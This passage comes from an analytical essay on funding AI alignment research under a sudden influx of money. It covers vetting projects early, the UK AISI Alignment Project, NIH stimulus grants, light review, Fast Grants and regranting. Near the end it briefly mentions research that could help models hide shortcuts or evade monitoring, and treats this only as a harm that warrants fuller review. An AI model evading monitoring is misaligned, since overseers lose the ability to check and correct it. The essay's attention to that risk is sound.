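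The case for giving early also depends on the charity. One commenter thought the listing probably wouldn't help groups that campaign to pause AI development. If so, a donor to those groups has less reason to hurry, because funding for them will be just as scarce next year. Research into how AI models work is more likely to attract the new donors, and the commenter suggested paying early to train people for it. The example funder needs to estimate the chance that new money reaches a particular organisation, which may be well below 70%.

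Another commenter doubted that small donors could gain much from timing, because large funders who foresee the surge should already be spending more, until a dollar does about as much good now as it would later. That would be right if large funders could spend freely, but staff time limits Coefficient's grants, and its plan to more than double its AI safety giving in 2026 doesn't look like spending spread evenly over time. A donor who already knows a good organisation can give to it without waiting for Coefficient's staff.

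Early funding can leave an organisation worse off if the organisation hires permanent staff in expectation of gifts that never come, as some grantees found when FTX collapsed in 2022. To help an organisation prepare, a donor could fund a manager's first two years or make a planning grant, and say plainly that further funding is not certain.

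## Vetting projects in advance and keeping an approved pool

Once a project has a plan and a team, a funder can vet it before any money arrives. Projects that pass go into an approved pool and then need only money. With half its staff time free, the example funder could approve about 16 projects, and 12 of them would still be good after nine months. Early vetting is worthwhile only if most of the checks are still valid when the money comes.

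### What a funder can check early

The funder can do most of the vetting early and, just before paying, recheck the few things that may have changed. A former colleague's account of how a founder treats staff will be as useful in nine months as it is today, but the founder's availability can change within a week.

| Subject | Check in advance | Recheck at payment |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Could the first experiment answer the question? | Has someone published the answer, or has a new model changed the question? |
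| People | What do former colleagues say, including some the applicant didn't suggest? | Are the lead and core staff still available? |
| Legal standing | Is there a registered organisation with sound accounts that can receive the money? | Has the team changed its host or legal form? |
| Budget | Are salaries, compute and overheads realistic? | Has another funder paid for part of the work? |
| Possible harms | What could go wrong, and what will the team keep private? | Have newer models made the method more dangerous? |

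Some rechecks involve only paperwork. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the institute signs its agreement with a researcher's university, so the agreement ends if the researcher moves to another one. The funder then has to redo the legal work, even if the move doesn't affect the science.

A grant from another funder is easier to miss. Suppose the written-reasoning team asks for $800,000 and gets $500,000 from another funder while waiting. The project is as good as before but now needs only $300,000. UK AISI let applicants combine its money with other grants as long as they declared them.

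### How the Alignment Project used late money

The closest real case is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Applicants first sent an outline of up to 1,200 words. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled staff to choose among the outlines in the week after the deadline, or more than 100 outlines a day. Staff judged each outline on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and it had to pass on all five. The institute also checked each applicant's legal registration, finances and risk of fraud.

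It shortlisted 101 proposals, which the applicants then improved with their research sponsors. A separate panel judged the full proposals, because a sponsor who has worked on a plan for weeks may want it to win.

In a public appeal in late 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that the fund had about 100 very promising proposals and was £13–17 million short. OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners helped bring the fund's total to £27 million. On 20 February 2026, the government announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

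OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money created no new selection process and allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The awards average £450,000, so OpenAI's share would cover about 12. All the late money, £12 million, would cover about 27, while the original £15 million would have paid for only 33.

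These are averages, because neither OpenAI nor the institute has published which funder paid for which project. The late money may have gone to the next proposals on a single ranked list. But the institute's rules let each partner score proposals by its own criteria, so some partners may have chosen projects out of that order. OpenAI says it didn't influence the process, but the other late partners have made no similar statement. How well lower-ranked projects turn out is a separate question.

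The pool clearly saved the new donors time, because a fresh call would have taken 14–16 weeks on the institute's own timetable. It is less clear whether the teams that the original £15 million could have paid for had to wait. The institute had planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November, three months before the public announcement. The government made that announcement on the last day of an AI summit in India, so some applicants may have heard privately long before. But if the institute held back every decision while it looked for more money, about 33 teams waited so that another 27 could be funded.

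That leaves 41 shortlisted proposals without an award. The panel may have found them too weak, or the money may have run out. At the average award, funding all 101 would have cost about £45 million, well above the £28–32 million that Irving's appeal implied. He probably expected the panel to reject some proposals or budgets to shrink. Another funder who wanted to fund the remaining proposals would first need to ask the institute which ones the panel had approved.

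The institute told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round. That round is now unlikely to open in 2026, although UK AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes. The institute gives no reason for the change. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit, and other members of the alignment team joined him at Sequent. Their departure may be unrelated to the decision, but it means that several of the people who knew the unfunded proposals best no longer work at the institute.

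### Pandemic studies that waited for an outbreak

British medical researchers have kept approved projects waiting for much longer. When swine flu spread in 2009, the National Institute for Health Research, a government funder, quickly funded new studies. Some still finished too late to affect patients' care much, while a team funded in 2008 published its results within weeks of the first British cases. In 2012 the funder therefore paid for a set of studies that researchers would design, test and get approved, then leave dormant until the next flu pandemic. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers kept these studies ready.

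In 2018 the funder asked the researchers to adapt their flu studies to other new infections. *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight of the nine studies were activated for COVID-19. The table shows their status in spring 2020.

| Study | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telephone survey of public behaviour | Started first, with no substantial changes |
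| Illness in pregnancy | Collected data on COVID-19 instead of flu |
| Records and samples from hospital patients | Enrolled over 3,250 patients by 31 March |
| Computer model of the epidemic | Already running on seasonal flu, then adapted |
| Family doctors' decisions to send patients to hospital | Added telephone consultations |
| Triage in emergency departments | Widened to other infections and to ambulances, after a fast ethics review |
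| Effects of vaccines and drugs | Added new data, and was still getting ethics and privacy permissions |
| Trial of steroids | Became part of RECOVERY, a larger trial of several treatments |
| Blood samples from a household survey | Could not start |

Eight out of nine is an impressive rate after eight years, but it is slightly generous because it includes a study on hospital patients that the 2019 paper leaves out, which had money from another funder, the Medical Research Council. Without that study, the rate is seven out of eight, and one of those seven was still waiting for permissions. The people reporting the results also ran the studies, and they had no comparison group of similar studies that started from scratch in 2020.

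The household study failed because it relied on a national health survey whose staff visited people at home, and social distancing stopped the visits. Simpson and colleagues had noted a year earlier that the study depended on the survey continuing during a pandemic, but the researchers had no substitute ready. An alignment project that needs one company's unreleased model has a similar weakness, because the company may withdraw access during a crisis, when the results may matter most.

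Keeping the dormant studies ready took continual work. Hospital research offices kept trying to close them, because their systems had no category for a study that was approved but not yet collecting data. Family doctors moved away from the records software that one study used, so its researchers had to add a second system. More households gave up their landlines, which made a telephone survey less representative. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) describes yearly checks on whether each of 40 sites in the steroid trial was still ready and interested.

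The steroid team also rehearsed in autumn 2015 by activating the trial at one hospital, with a junior doctor as the patient and sterile water as the drug. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) put the cost at £1,995, nearly all of it staff time. The drug supply reached the hospital after 28 days, just within the four weeks the team had allowed. But the team found outdated documents, wrong contact details and a delay because the only person qualified to release the drug was away. The stock system also required pharmacists to unpack boxes whose order determined which patients would get the real treatment. The team fixed these problems and appointed two deputies for the chief investigator.

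A funder can rehearse even more cheaply by making a small payment, such as a planning grant, to one recipient of each legal type. If the recipient's lawyers take six weeks to approve the agreement, the funder finds out early enough to change it.

Advance approval can't cover questions nobody foresaw. The review *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics* recommends preparing studies in advance but says that funders and regulators also need a fast route for new ones. It cites a French trial of steroids in 2009 whose researchers concluded that they could have started a month earlier, before the peak of infections, if they had sought scientific, financial, regulatory and ethical approval at the same time instead of one after another. Lim and colleagues report that what appears to be the same trial recruited 26 of the 438 patients it needed. A grantmaker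 can likewise ask for references, check the accounts and send the plan out for review in the same week, at least for proposals that pass a first reading.

An approved pool can cover only the needs its planners expect. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of measures such as distancing and testing, found that the evidence for individual measures was still weak after COVID-19 and recommended more "sleeper" studies. The earlier sleeper studies had mostly covered patients, drugs and forecasts.

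### Keeping the pool current

The pandemic researchers had to explain repeatedly why their studies existed. A small funder has the opposite problem, since nobody outside will notice if it forgets an approved project. The example funder could use this procedure:

1. One grantmaker owns each project, and a named colleague can take over.
2. At approval, the owner records an expiry date and the events that would cancel the approval, such as the lead taking another job.
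3. Every two months, the owner asks the team whether its staff, host, budget or other funding has changed.
4. When the money arrives, the owner speaks to the lead, searches for new results and confirms the legal and bank details.
5. If the expiry date passes first, the project leaves the pool unless the owner has repeated those checks and set a new date.

The expiry date of an approval should depend on the project's topic. Under the earlier assumptions, an ordinary project has an 83% chance of still being good six months after approval. A project that depends on the behaviour of the newest models has a 59% chance after three months. Six months is a reasonable limit for ordinary projects, and three months is reasonable for those that depend on the newest models.

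Keeping the approved pool current takes little time. If the funder approves its 16 projects at a steady rate over nine months, each project waits four and a half months on average. Two half-hour check-ins per project take 16 hours in all. A final three-hour recheck of each adds at most 48, bringing the total to at most 64 hours. Vetting all 16 again from the beginning would take 480 hours.

The check-ins also give the funder time to react. If it learns in the fifth month that a team has split up, it can use the remaining four months to vet a replacement. A funder that finds out only on the day the money arrives may fill the gap in its plan with whatever is easiest to approve.

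### Sharing checks between funders

A new donor who wants to support alignment research usually starts by working out who does what, who needs money and whom to trust. Other donors have already done this work, and applicants answer similar questions for each of them. grantmaking.ai, a public database that a small team launched in April 2026, aims to reduce this repetition. The team fills in a page for each organisation, researcher or project from public sources. Those listed can then take over their page and add how much money they need, how long their current funds will last and where else they have applied. Experienced reviewers can publish lists of their favourite projects and explain their choices.

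The database should help most with facts that are the same for every donor, such as a project's aims, budget and remaining funds. It could also show whether a project needs more money, which is often hard for outsiders to tell. Each donor will still have to decide whether the project is worth the cost, and charities that hold donor-advised funds will still make their own checks.

The team began by planning a $1 million round of small grants to test the system. It is not yet clear how many donors have found projects through the database, or whether they do fewer checks of their own as a result. The reduction in checks would be the better measure, because a donor can browse hundreds of pages and still investigate every project from scratch.

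Confidential references are the main thing a public page can't contain. A former employee might tell a grantmaker by phone that a founder screamed at his staff, but few people would publish that under their own name about someone they may work with again. If reviewers post only praise, a donor can't tell whether a project without any has a serious problem or whether no reviewer has noticed it. Applicants also have a reason to leave refusals off their pages. Naming the funders who have investigated the project on its page would partly solve this, because a new donor could call them. Those funders could share their conclusions and, if a referee agrees, what the referee said.

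When funders share conclusions, one mistaken review can mislead several of them. Suppose five funders consider the same project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds a harmful project is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If they all rely on one review, it falls to 10%. But relying on one review also raises the chance that a good project gets no funding, from 0.03% (0.2^5) to 20%.

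Real funders fall in between, because they already talk to each other and ask many of the same experts. But the calculation suggests that they should share warnings about harm freely and judge merit independently. They should also record where each opinion came from, because three endorsements that trace back to the same source are little more evidence than one.

Reviewers and applicants also overlap in a field this small. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, received one of its grants. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. A public database that relies on volunteer reviewers would need a similar rule, because the people who know a project best are often its collaborators or rivals.

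### Why a project is still available

Adverse selection occurs when the choices of better-informed people leave everyone else with the worse options. If established funders have already funded the best proposals, a new donor will see mostly the ones they passed over. How worried the donor should be depends on why the funders passed them over.

Suppose half of all proposals are good, and an established funder that investigates a proposal funds 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones. A proposal it investigated and rejected then has only a 20% chance of being good. But if the funder had time to investigate only half of the proposals and rejected the rest unread, an unread proposal still has a 50% chance of being good. If the new donor can't tell whether a rejected proposal was investigated, the chance that it is good is 40%.

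Asking the earlier funder one question can therefore change the odds from 40% to either 20% or 50%. The new donor should ask the applicant for permission first and treat a refusal as a warning. The answer may well be favourable, since Hazell saw plausible proposals at Coefficient fail mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. A funder may also have rejected a project for being outside the funder's remit or too small to bother with.

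The same process happens in the approved pool. The teams most likely to leave are those with other offers, and they are often the strongest. So the 12 projects that remain after nine months may be weaker on average than the 16 the funder approved. Check-ins can't prevent this. If the example funder can afford to pay one or two projects early from its ordinary budget, it should consider choosing the teams it is most likely to lose.

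### Waiting applicants and opportunists

An approved team can mistake approval for a promise of funding. On the earlier assumptions, a team that joins the example funder's pool at the start has about a 53% chance of receiving any money. The funder should tell the team this in writing, give a date by which the funder will know more, and encourage the team to accept other money in the meantime.

Other funders also need to know that an approved project may still be unfunded. If they hear that the example funder has approved a project, they may assume that funder has paid for it and look elsewhere. Irving's appeal avoided this problem by stating publicly how many proposals looked promising and how much more money was needed.

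Rejected applicants also benefit from a quick answer. The Alignment Project gave no individual feedback to the roughly 700 applicants it didn't shortlist, but it planned to notify them within about a week of the deadline so they could apply elsewhere.

News that funding is easy to get will also attract people who care little about alignment and relabel work they already wanted to do. Some of them will be good researchers with a weak reason for applying, and a few may be dishonest. AI tools have made fluent proposals easy to write, so polished writing is now poor evidence that a team understands the problem.

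An unfamiliar name is also poor evidence that a project is weak. The Alignment Project invited people who had never worked on alignment, and one of its awards went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. The group plans to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and what happens when designers make a system forget. A funder that accepted only established alignment researchers would have missed this group.

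It is more useful to ask applicants what they would work on without the grant and which result would make them stop. Someone who has relabelled an old project usually struggles to answer the second question. The funder can also compare the proposal with the applicant's previous grants to see whether the planned work has changed or only the introduction. The Alignment Project's sponsors had a further advantage in that applicants spent several weeks in detailed discussion with a specialist, which makes it hard to fake an interest in a problem.

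Even opportunists who never get a grant take up the funder's time. Suppose they double the number of proposals, so that the example funder approves one in six instead of one in three. If it spends 30 hours on every proposal, each approval now takes 180 hours instead of 90. If it can reject the five weak proposals after 10 hours each, an approval takes 80 hours.

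## How much quality is lost by choosing faster or funding more

A funder without enough grantmakers can approve some proposals it would normally reject, or spend less time on each one. Approving more means funding projects that reviewers ranked lower, and spending less time makes the ranking less reliable. The best evidence on both comes from medical research, where funders have kept scores and results for thousands of grants.

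### Projects the NIH had already turned down

The 2009 stimulus gave the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) $10.4 billion to commit within two years, on top of a regular annual budget of about $30 billion. The NIH used part of it to fund applications that reviewers had rated well but that the regular budget couldn't cover. By its own count, it funded 3,869 of these in the 2009 fiscal year, for $1.41 billion. Nearly all the scientists had applied before they knew about the extra money, so researchers could later compare the projects the NIH chose first with those it added once it had more money.

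*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these extra projects with 9,866 funded from the regular budget under the same calls. It measured impact by the citations to each project's most-cited paper. The extra projects had 9.9% fewer citations per project and 13.8% fewer per dollar. About 7% of the regular projects with papers produced one in the top 5% of the sample, and the extra projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to do so. The extra projects were no more likely to publish nothing.

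Most of the gap in average citations came from the R01, the NIH's standard grant for a full research project. Park and colleagues found much less difference among small exploratory grants, perhaps because nobody can tell in advance which exploratory work will succeed. Many new alignment projects are closer to exploratory grants than to R01s.

The gap nearly vanished when the researchers accounted for team size, recent funding, the institution's record and similar facts. But they measured team size by counting the people named as authors on each project's papers. A successful project publishes more papers and so names more people, which makes team size partly a result of success. Their suggestion that the NIH may have had little insight beyond what can be learned from such facts therefore goes too far.

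GAO's *National Institutes of Health* (2010) reports that, besides a project's place on the list, staff choosing the extra projects considered where the money would go, how many jobs it might create and whether the project could make progress within two years. Some of the lost impact may come from those criteria. The regular group also includes outstanding proposals that any process would have funded, so the last regular project and the first extra one probably differed by less than the two groups' averages did.

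The extra money did not fund bolder science. Citations varied 18–25% more among the regular projects than among the extra ones, which more often involved scientists who had held NIH grants before. State highway departments made a similar choice when they resurfaced roads to meet their stimulus deadlines.

### Why the heart institute found no gap

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH, planned to spend some of its stimulus money on applications that ranked between the 15.1 and 25th percentiles (lower is better) and could make significant advances with a two-year grant. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared the results with those of the institute's regular grants from the same year.

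| | Regular grants | Extra grants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median length, with extensions | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Papers by May 2014 | 3,895 | 996 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

The last row adjusts citations for each paper's subject, type and year, and the small difference there could easily be chance. The extra projects produced fewer papers per grant, 6.0 against 8.5, but they had a little over half the money. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) found the same pattern in 6,873 of the institute's grants from 1980 to 2011. Better-ranked grants produced somewhat more top papers each, but not more per dollar, because they also had bigger budgets.

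That can't be the whole explanation, since Park and colleagues also found a gap per dollar. An error in their cost figures could account for all of that gap. They left continuation payments out of their sample, and their average regular project cost only $364,000, so they appear to have counted just the first year's money. If regular grants generally ran longer, as the heart institute's did, counting only the first year made them look cheaper than they were.

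Chance may also have hidden a real difference at the heart institute. Impact per dollar varied so much within each group that, on a rough calculation, the extra grants could have been anywhere from 20% worse to 40% better. The institute picked projects that suited two-year grants, so its results are a poor guide to projects that need five years.

A third comparison, of NIH grants to small businesses, is too small to settle the question. It compared 479 firms that got regular funding with 19 that got stimulus money. Conor Gowder, in an article for the innovation policy group SSTI, concluded that the NIH could fund many more firms without lowering quality, but the researchers themselves were reluctant to draw strong conclusions. Within four years, 17% of the regular firms and 11% of the stimulus firms had attracted venture capital, but that 11% was only two firms, and one more would have raised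 it to 16%. The stimulus firms' later patents drew more than twice as many citations, but only seven of those firms had any.

None of these comparisons measures what a grant added. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that a standard NIH grant led to only about one more paper over five years, a 7% increase, possibly because scientists who missed out found money elsewhere. Funding a lower-ranked project with no other funder could therefore add more than funding a higher-ranked one with several.

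Suppose the example funder lowers its bar and approves two proposals in five instead of one in three. It then needs about 133 proposals instead of 160 to reach its 53 approvals, which saves 800 hours. About nine of the 53 would be projects it would otherwise have rejected. If those nine are 10% worse than the rest, the pool loses less than 2% of its value. If they are half as good, it loses about 8%.

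The 10% figure may be too hopeful for alignment. The NIH was funding only about 17% of new proposals at the time, so it had many good ones left to fund, and the extra projects in Park and colleagues' sample added just 28% to the regular number. Although its impact per dollar held steady, Coefficient's technical team found few excellent projects that it had missed, and a funder with a short list reaches weak projects sooner.

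### What reviewers' scores can predict

The largest test of NIH reviewers' scores covers more than 130,000 grants funded from 1980 to 2008. Within the same field and year, grants scored about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. The reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

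*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything lower. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

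Both findings can be true because research outcomes vary so widely. Even among grants scored in the top 20%, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations on average, or 96 fewer over ten points. The median grant had about 128. That is a real loss across thousands of grants, though the score is nearly useless for predicting how any single grant will do. Fang and colleagues suspect that timing explains part of the trend, because citations became more common over the decades while the NIH became stricter about scores.

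If a funder makes 40 grants and their results vary as much as those of the NIH grants, where the standard deviation was twice the mean, chance alone will move the average result by about 30%. Careless selection could lower that average by 15% without the funder ever being able to detect it in its own results.

Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, and suggest that the NIH select the top 20% and then choose among those by lottery or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its exploratory grants. The evidence for Fang and colleagues' proposal is incomplete because it covers only grants that the NIH funded, and nobody knows how badly the rejected ones would have done.

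### Experiments with lighter review

The Swiss National Science Foundation tested a quicker process on 134 applications for research fellowships in 2019. In the official process, two panel members scored each application. The foundation funded the highest-scoring ones, rejected the lowest, and sent the 67 in the middle to a panel meeting. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) reports what would have happened if the foundation had used only the two scores and drawn lots to break ties.

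The two methods agreed on 87% of applications, but that figure includes the clear cases, which the same two scores had already decided in both methods. In the middle group, the methods agreed on 73%. When Bieri and colleagues added a third reviewer from outside the panel, overall agreement fell to 81%. But in earlier studies, two independent full panels judging the same applications also agreed only 65–83% of the time. Dropping the meetings would have cut costs by 55% and given applicants an answer at least a month sooner. Nobody has followed the fellows to find out whether the meetings chose better ones.

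An Australian scheme that offered grants of up to A$80,000 for health services research went further. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) reports that applicants wrote at most 1,200 words and reviewers spent an average of 36 minutes on each proposal before meeting. The best applicants then had a 20-minute interview, and everyone had a decision within eight weeks. The scheme hasn't reported how the funded projects turned out.

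It did save applicants a lot of time, as they spent about seven days on a proposal, compared with 34 for Australia's main medical research funder. If a longer form took each of the example funder's 160 applicants another 27 days, the total would be 4,320 days, or nearly 20 working years. Much of that time would come from researchers the funder wants doing alignment work.

### What Fast Grants did in 48 hours

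Fast Grants began in April 2020, when its founders learned that leading virologists were still waiting for permission to spend existing grants on COVID-19. They wanted an application form that took less than half an hour, a decision within 48 hours and payment a few days later. They launched about ten days after having the idea. The founders report in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) that they expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 serious ones in a week. Over the year they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants.

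Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20–40 hours handling more than 6,000 applications between them, or four to eight minutes per application. At least three people read every proposal that won money, but a proposal needed only one or two strong supporters to be funded. The first round met the 48-hour target. Later rounds took up to two weeks, because reviewers often had to look more closely at earlier results.

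Eight minutes were enough partly because others had already done much of the vetting. Applicants had to run their own labs or research programmes and already be working on COVID-19. Universities had hired them, and they had equipment and staff. A new alignment team may have none of this. The founders had hoped to find good work outside the most famous universities, but a large share of the money went to the top twenty, even though reviewers didn't formally score reputation.

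In a survey, 64% of recipients said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. Recipients have reason to overstate the grant's effect, and the founders concede that most would probably have found money eventually. They guess that some important work happened about six months sooner. They doubt that more time would have changed many decisions, but they had no slower process to compare with. They don't recommend 48-hour decisions for everything.

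Fast funding also didn't speed up the approvals that projects needed from other institutions. The founders paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards and similar offices were slow to approve them.

Government can move quickly too. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH* describes two programmes at the US National Science Foundation that skip outside peer review and usually pay within a month, compared with 9–12 months for a typical federal grant. Both existed before the pandemic, so staff didn't have to invent a procedure during it. A commenter in the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* recalls that Lightspeed Grants took much longer than expected, and partly blames a decision method that couldn't start until every input was in.

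### Where citations mislead

Almost all of this evidence comes from counting papers and citations, which are a poor measure of much alignment work. The best outcome for the written-reasoning project would be a developer changing how it trains its models, which could happen inside the company without any citations. A fellowship or a shared set of safety tests may also do a lot of good while producing few papers.

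A high citation count can even reflect harm. If the project published a reliable way to train models that hide their shortcuts, people trying to evade monitoring might cite it often. The NIH studies also gave papers several years to collect citations, but an alignment result may matter most in the few months before developers release the next model.

Funders therefore shouldn't rely much on the exact percentages from medicine. It is safer to assume that reviewers can usually spot a serious flaw but have trouble ranking the good proposals, because this pattern depends less on which measure is used. A funder could test its own choices by asking independent researchers, a year after payment, what anyone now does differently because of the project. These researchers shouldn't know how the funder rated it.

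### How long to review

A funder should keep reviewing a proposal only while the expected gain from a better choice outweighs the loss from delaying the project and using more of the grantmaker's time.

Take a $1.5 million project that could start now, and suppose the grantmaker is considering another week of calls, which would take 15 hours. All the probabilities here are invented. There is a 5% chance that the calls change the decision, and when they do, the money goes to something worth 30% of the grant more. The expected gain is

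0.05 × 0.30 × $1.5 million = $22,500.

A week's delay loses $7,000 of value at the usual rate of 2% a month, and fifteen hours of work cost $5,000 at the earlier rate of $30,000 for 90 hours. The calls are worth making at this total cost of $12,000. A second week would cost the same, but if it has only a 2% chance of changing the decision, its expected gain is $9,000, so the grantmaker should decide after the first week.

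For a $100,000 grant, the first week of calls would bring an expected gain of only $1,500 but still cost $5,000 in staff time. The value at stake and the cost of delay are both lower for a smaller grant, but the calls take just as many staff hours. So small grants deserve light review mainly because grantmakers' time is scarce.

While the example funder waits for its $60 million, an extra week on one proposal doesn't delay that project, because there is no money to pay for it yet, but it does leave less time for the others. The original plan gave each of the 160 proposals 30 hours, or 4,800 hours in total. Giving half of them 12 hours instead cuts the total to 3,360. The three grantmakers have only 2,970 hours, so they still couldn't finish every proposal, but they could have about $53 million of projects ready instead of $37 million.

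If only half their time is free, they would have about 18 projects ready instead of 12, with nine of the 18 lightly reviewed. Between five and six projects would then start six months sooner, each avoiding a 12% loss, for a total gain of about 0.64 of a project. Light review is therefore worthwhile as long as it lowers the average value of those nine projects by less than about 7%.

The Swiss test gives a rough idea of the likely loss. The lighter process would have replaced one in eight funded applications with a different one. If each replacement is worth 30% less than the project it displaced, the average loss is about 4%, and light review is worthwhile. If the replacements are worthless, the loss is 12.5%, and light review isn't worthwhile.

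The answer also depends on what else the funder could do with the money. If organisations it already knows could use the money on the first day at 95% of the value, the acceptable loss falls from 7% to 3%. The funder would then do better to review fewer new proposals properly and give the rest of the money to those organisations.

### Which proposals can take a light review

The funder doesn't have to sort the proposals in advance. In the same 3,360 hours, it can give all 160 a 12-hour review, then spend another 18 hours on each of the 80 where the answer is unclear or a mistake would be serious.

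| Proposal | Hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal for a team with a good record | 12 | The funder can check the last grant's results instead of predicting |
| Planning grant or short first experiment | 12 | Little money is at stake, and the funder can stop afterwards |
| Two sound proposals that reviewers can't separate | 12, then draw lots | More review would probably not reveal the better one |
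| Work that could help someone evade safeguards | 30 or more, with an outside expert | Nobody can undo publication |
| New organisation asking for several million dollars | 30 or more | Founders and staff leave other jobs, so stopping later is costly |

Possible harm justifies the extra hours of review even when it is unlikely. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of damage, and 18 more hours of review would halve that chance. The expected saving is $100,000, for about $6,000 of staff time. That saving doesn't depend on the size of the grant, so a $50,000 project that could help people build models that evade monitoring needs the full review too. Every light review should therefore check for harm, and any proposal that raises real doubt should go on to the full review.

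Twelve hours is also enough for two grantmakers to read the proposal separately and for one of them to call a former colleague the applicant didn't suggest. If the two readers disagree, the proposal should get the other 18 hours.

Renewals are the riskiest of the entries marked for 12 hours because they are so easy to approve. The NIH's extra money went more often to experienced scientists, and Fast Grants unintentionally favoured famous universities. The example funder could reserve some of its light reviews for small first grants to people it doesn't know. A mistake on one of these grants would lose little money, and a success would give the funder another team to consider for a larger grant.

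It could also check what light review misses by having a colleague give ten randomly chosen, lightly reviewed proposals the full 30 hours each, without knowing the original decisions. That would take 300 hours, so it should probably wait until the money has arrived. Ten proposals are also too few for a precise answer. If the colleague reached a different decision on one of them, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 45%. Several funders would learn much more by running the same check and combining their results.

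## Regranting: handing decisions to many people

A funder that can't review every proposal can use regranting, which means giving budgets to individuals who choose grants on its behalf, usually alongside another job. The funder still pays and can refuse a grant, but it no longer has to judge whether each project is worth the money.

### From a budget to a payment

The largest trial began in 2022 at the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It looked for people whose grant ideas its own staff would probably miss, and tended to favour those without easy access to other money. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, report that more than 100 people received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. At least 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget, and the fund assigned the two roles partly at random.

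Each regrantor had six months to use the money. They found a project, agreed a plan with the people who would run it, and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law. Unless they found a problem, they approved it, usually within 72 hours, and the fund then paid. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, which let him accept it instead of a pending job offer from a law firm.

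Regrantors who used up their budgets on good grants received more. The fund also paid them for the volume and quality of their grants, based partly on whether it later funded projects they had started. Paying for volume encourages otherwise inactive regrantors to make grants, but it is risky when nobody else checks whether those grants are good.

Manifund has run a smaller programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It looks for regrantors with taste, a supply of good leads and hustle, according to its *Who we'd like as regrantors*. For 2025, it gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and encouraged them to start new projects with $5,000–50,000. Money can reach a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million, made by 13 regrantors between April 2025 and June 2026. It names the regrantor for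 each grant and quotes the reasons for many. The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, which spares regrantors a flood of requests but prevents strangers with good projects from finding them.

### What regranting gains

By mid-June 2022, about ten weeks after the Future Fund expanded its pilot, regrantors had made 168 grants worth $31 million. Beckstead and colleagues believe they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these projects, which seemed about as good as the fund's other grants. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, though this excludes the regrantors' own hours.

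The fund would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. Regrantors therefore helped mainly by finding projects, and much less by backing ones the staff doubted. Asking the public for tips worked less well, and the fund dropped its "recommend a grant" form because the responses were less useful than the staff had hoped. The fund planned a systematic review of regranting for October, but FTX collapsed the next month, so these early impressions remain the main evidence.

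Local knowledge matters most for very small grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how the regrantor Joel Becker learned in 2023 that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to even ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker gave Long $7,200 to spend five weeks doing research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. A 30-hour review would have cost $10,000 at the rate assumed for the example funder, more than the grant.

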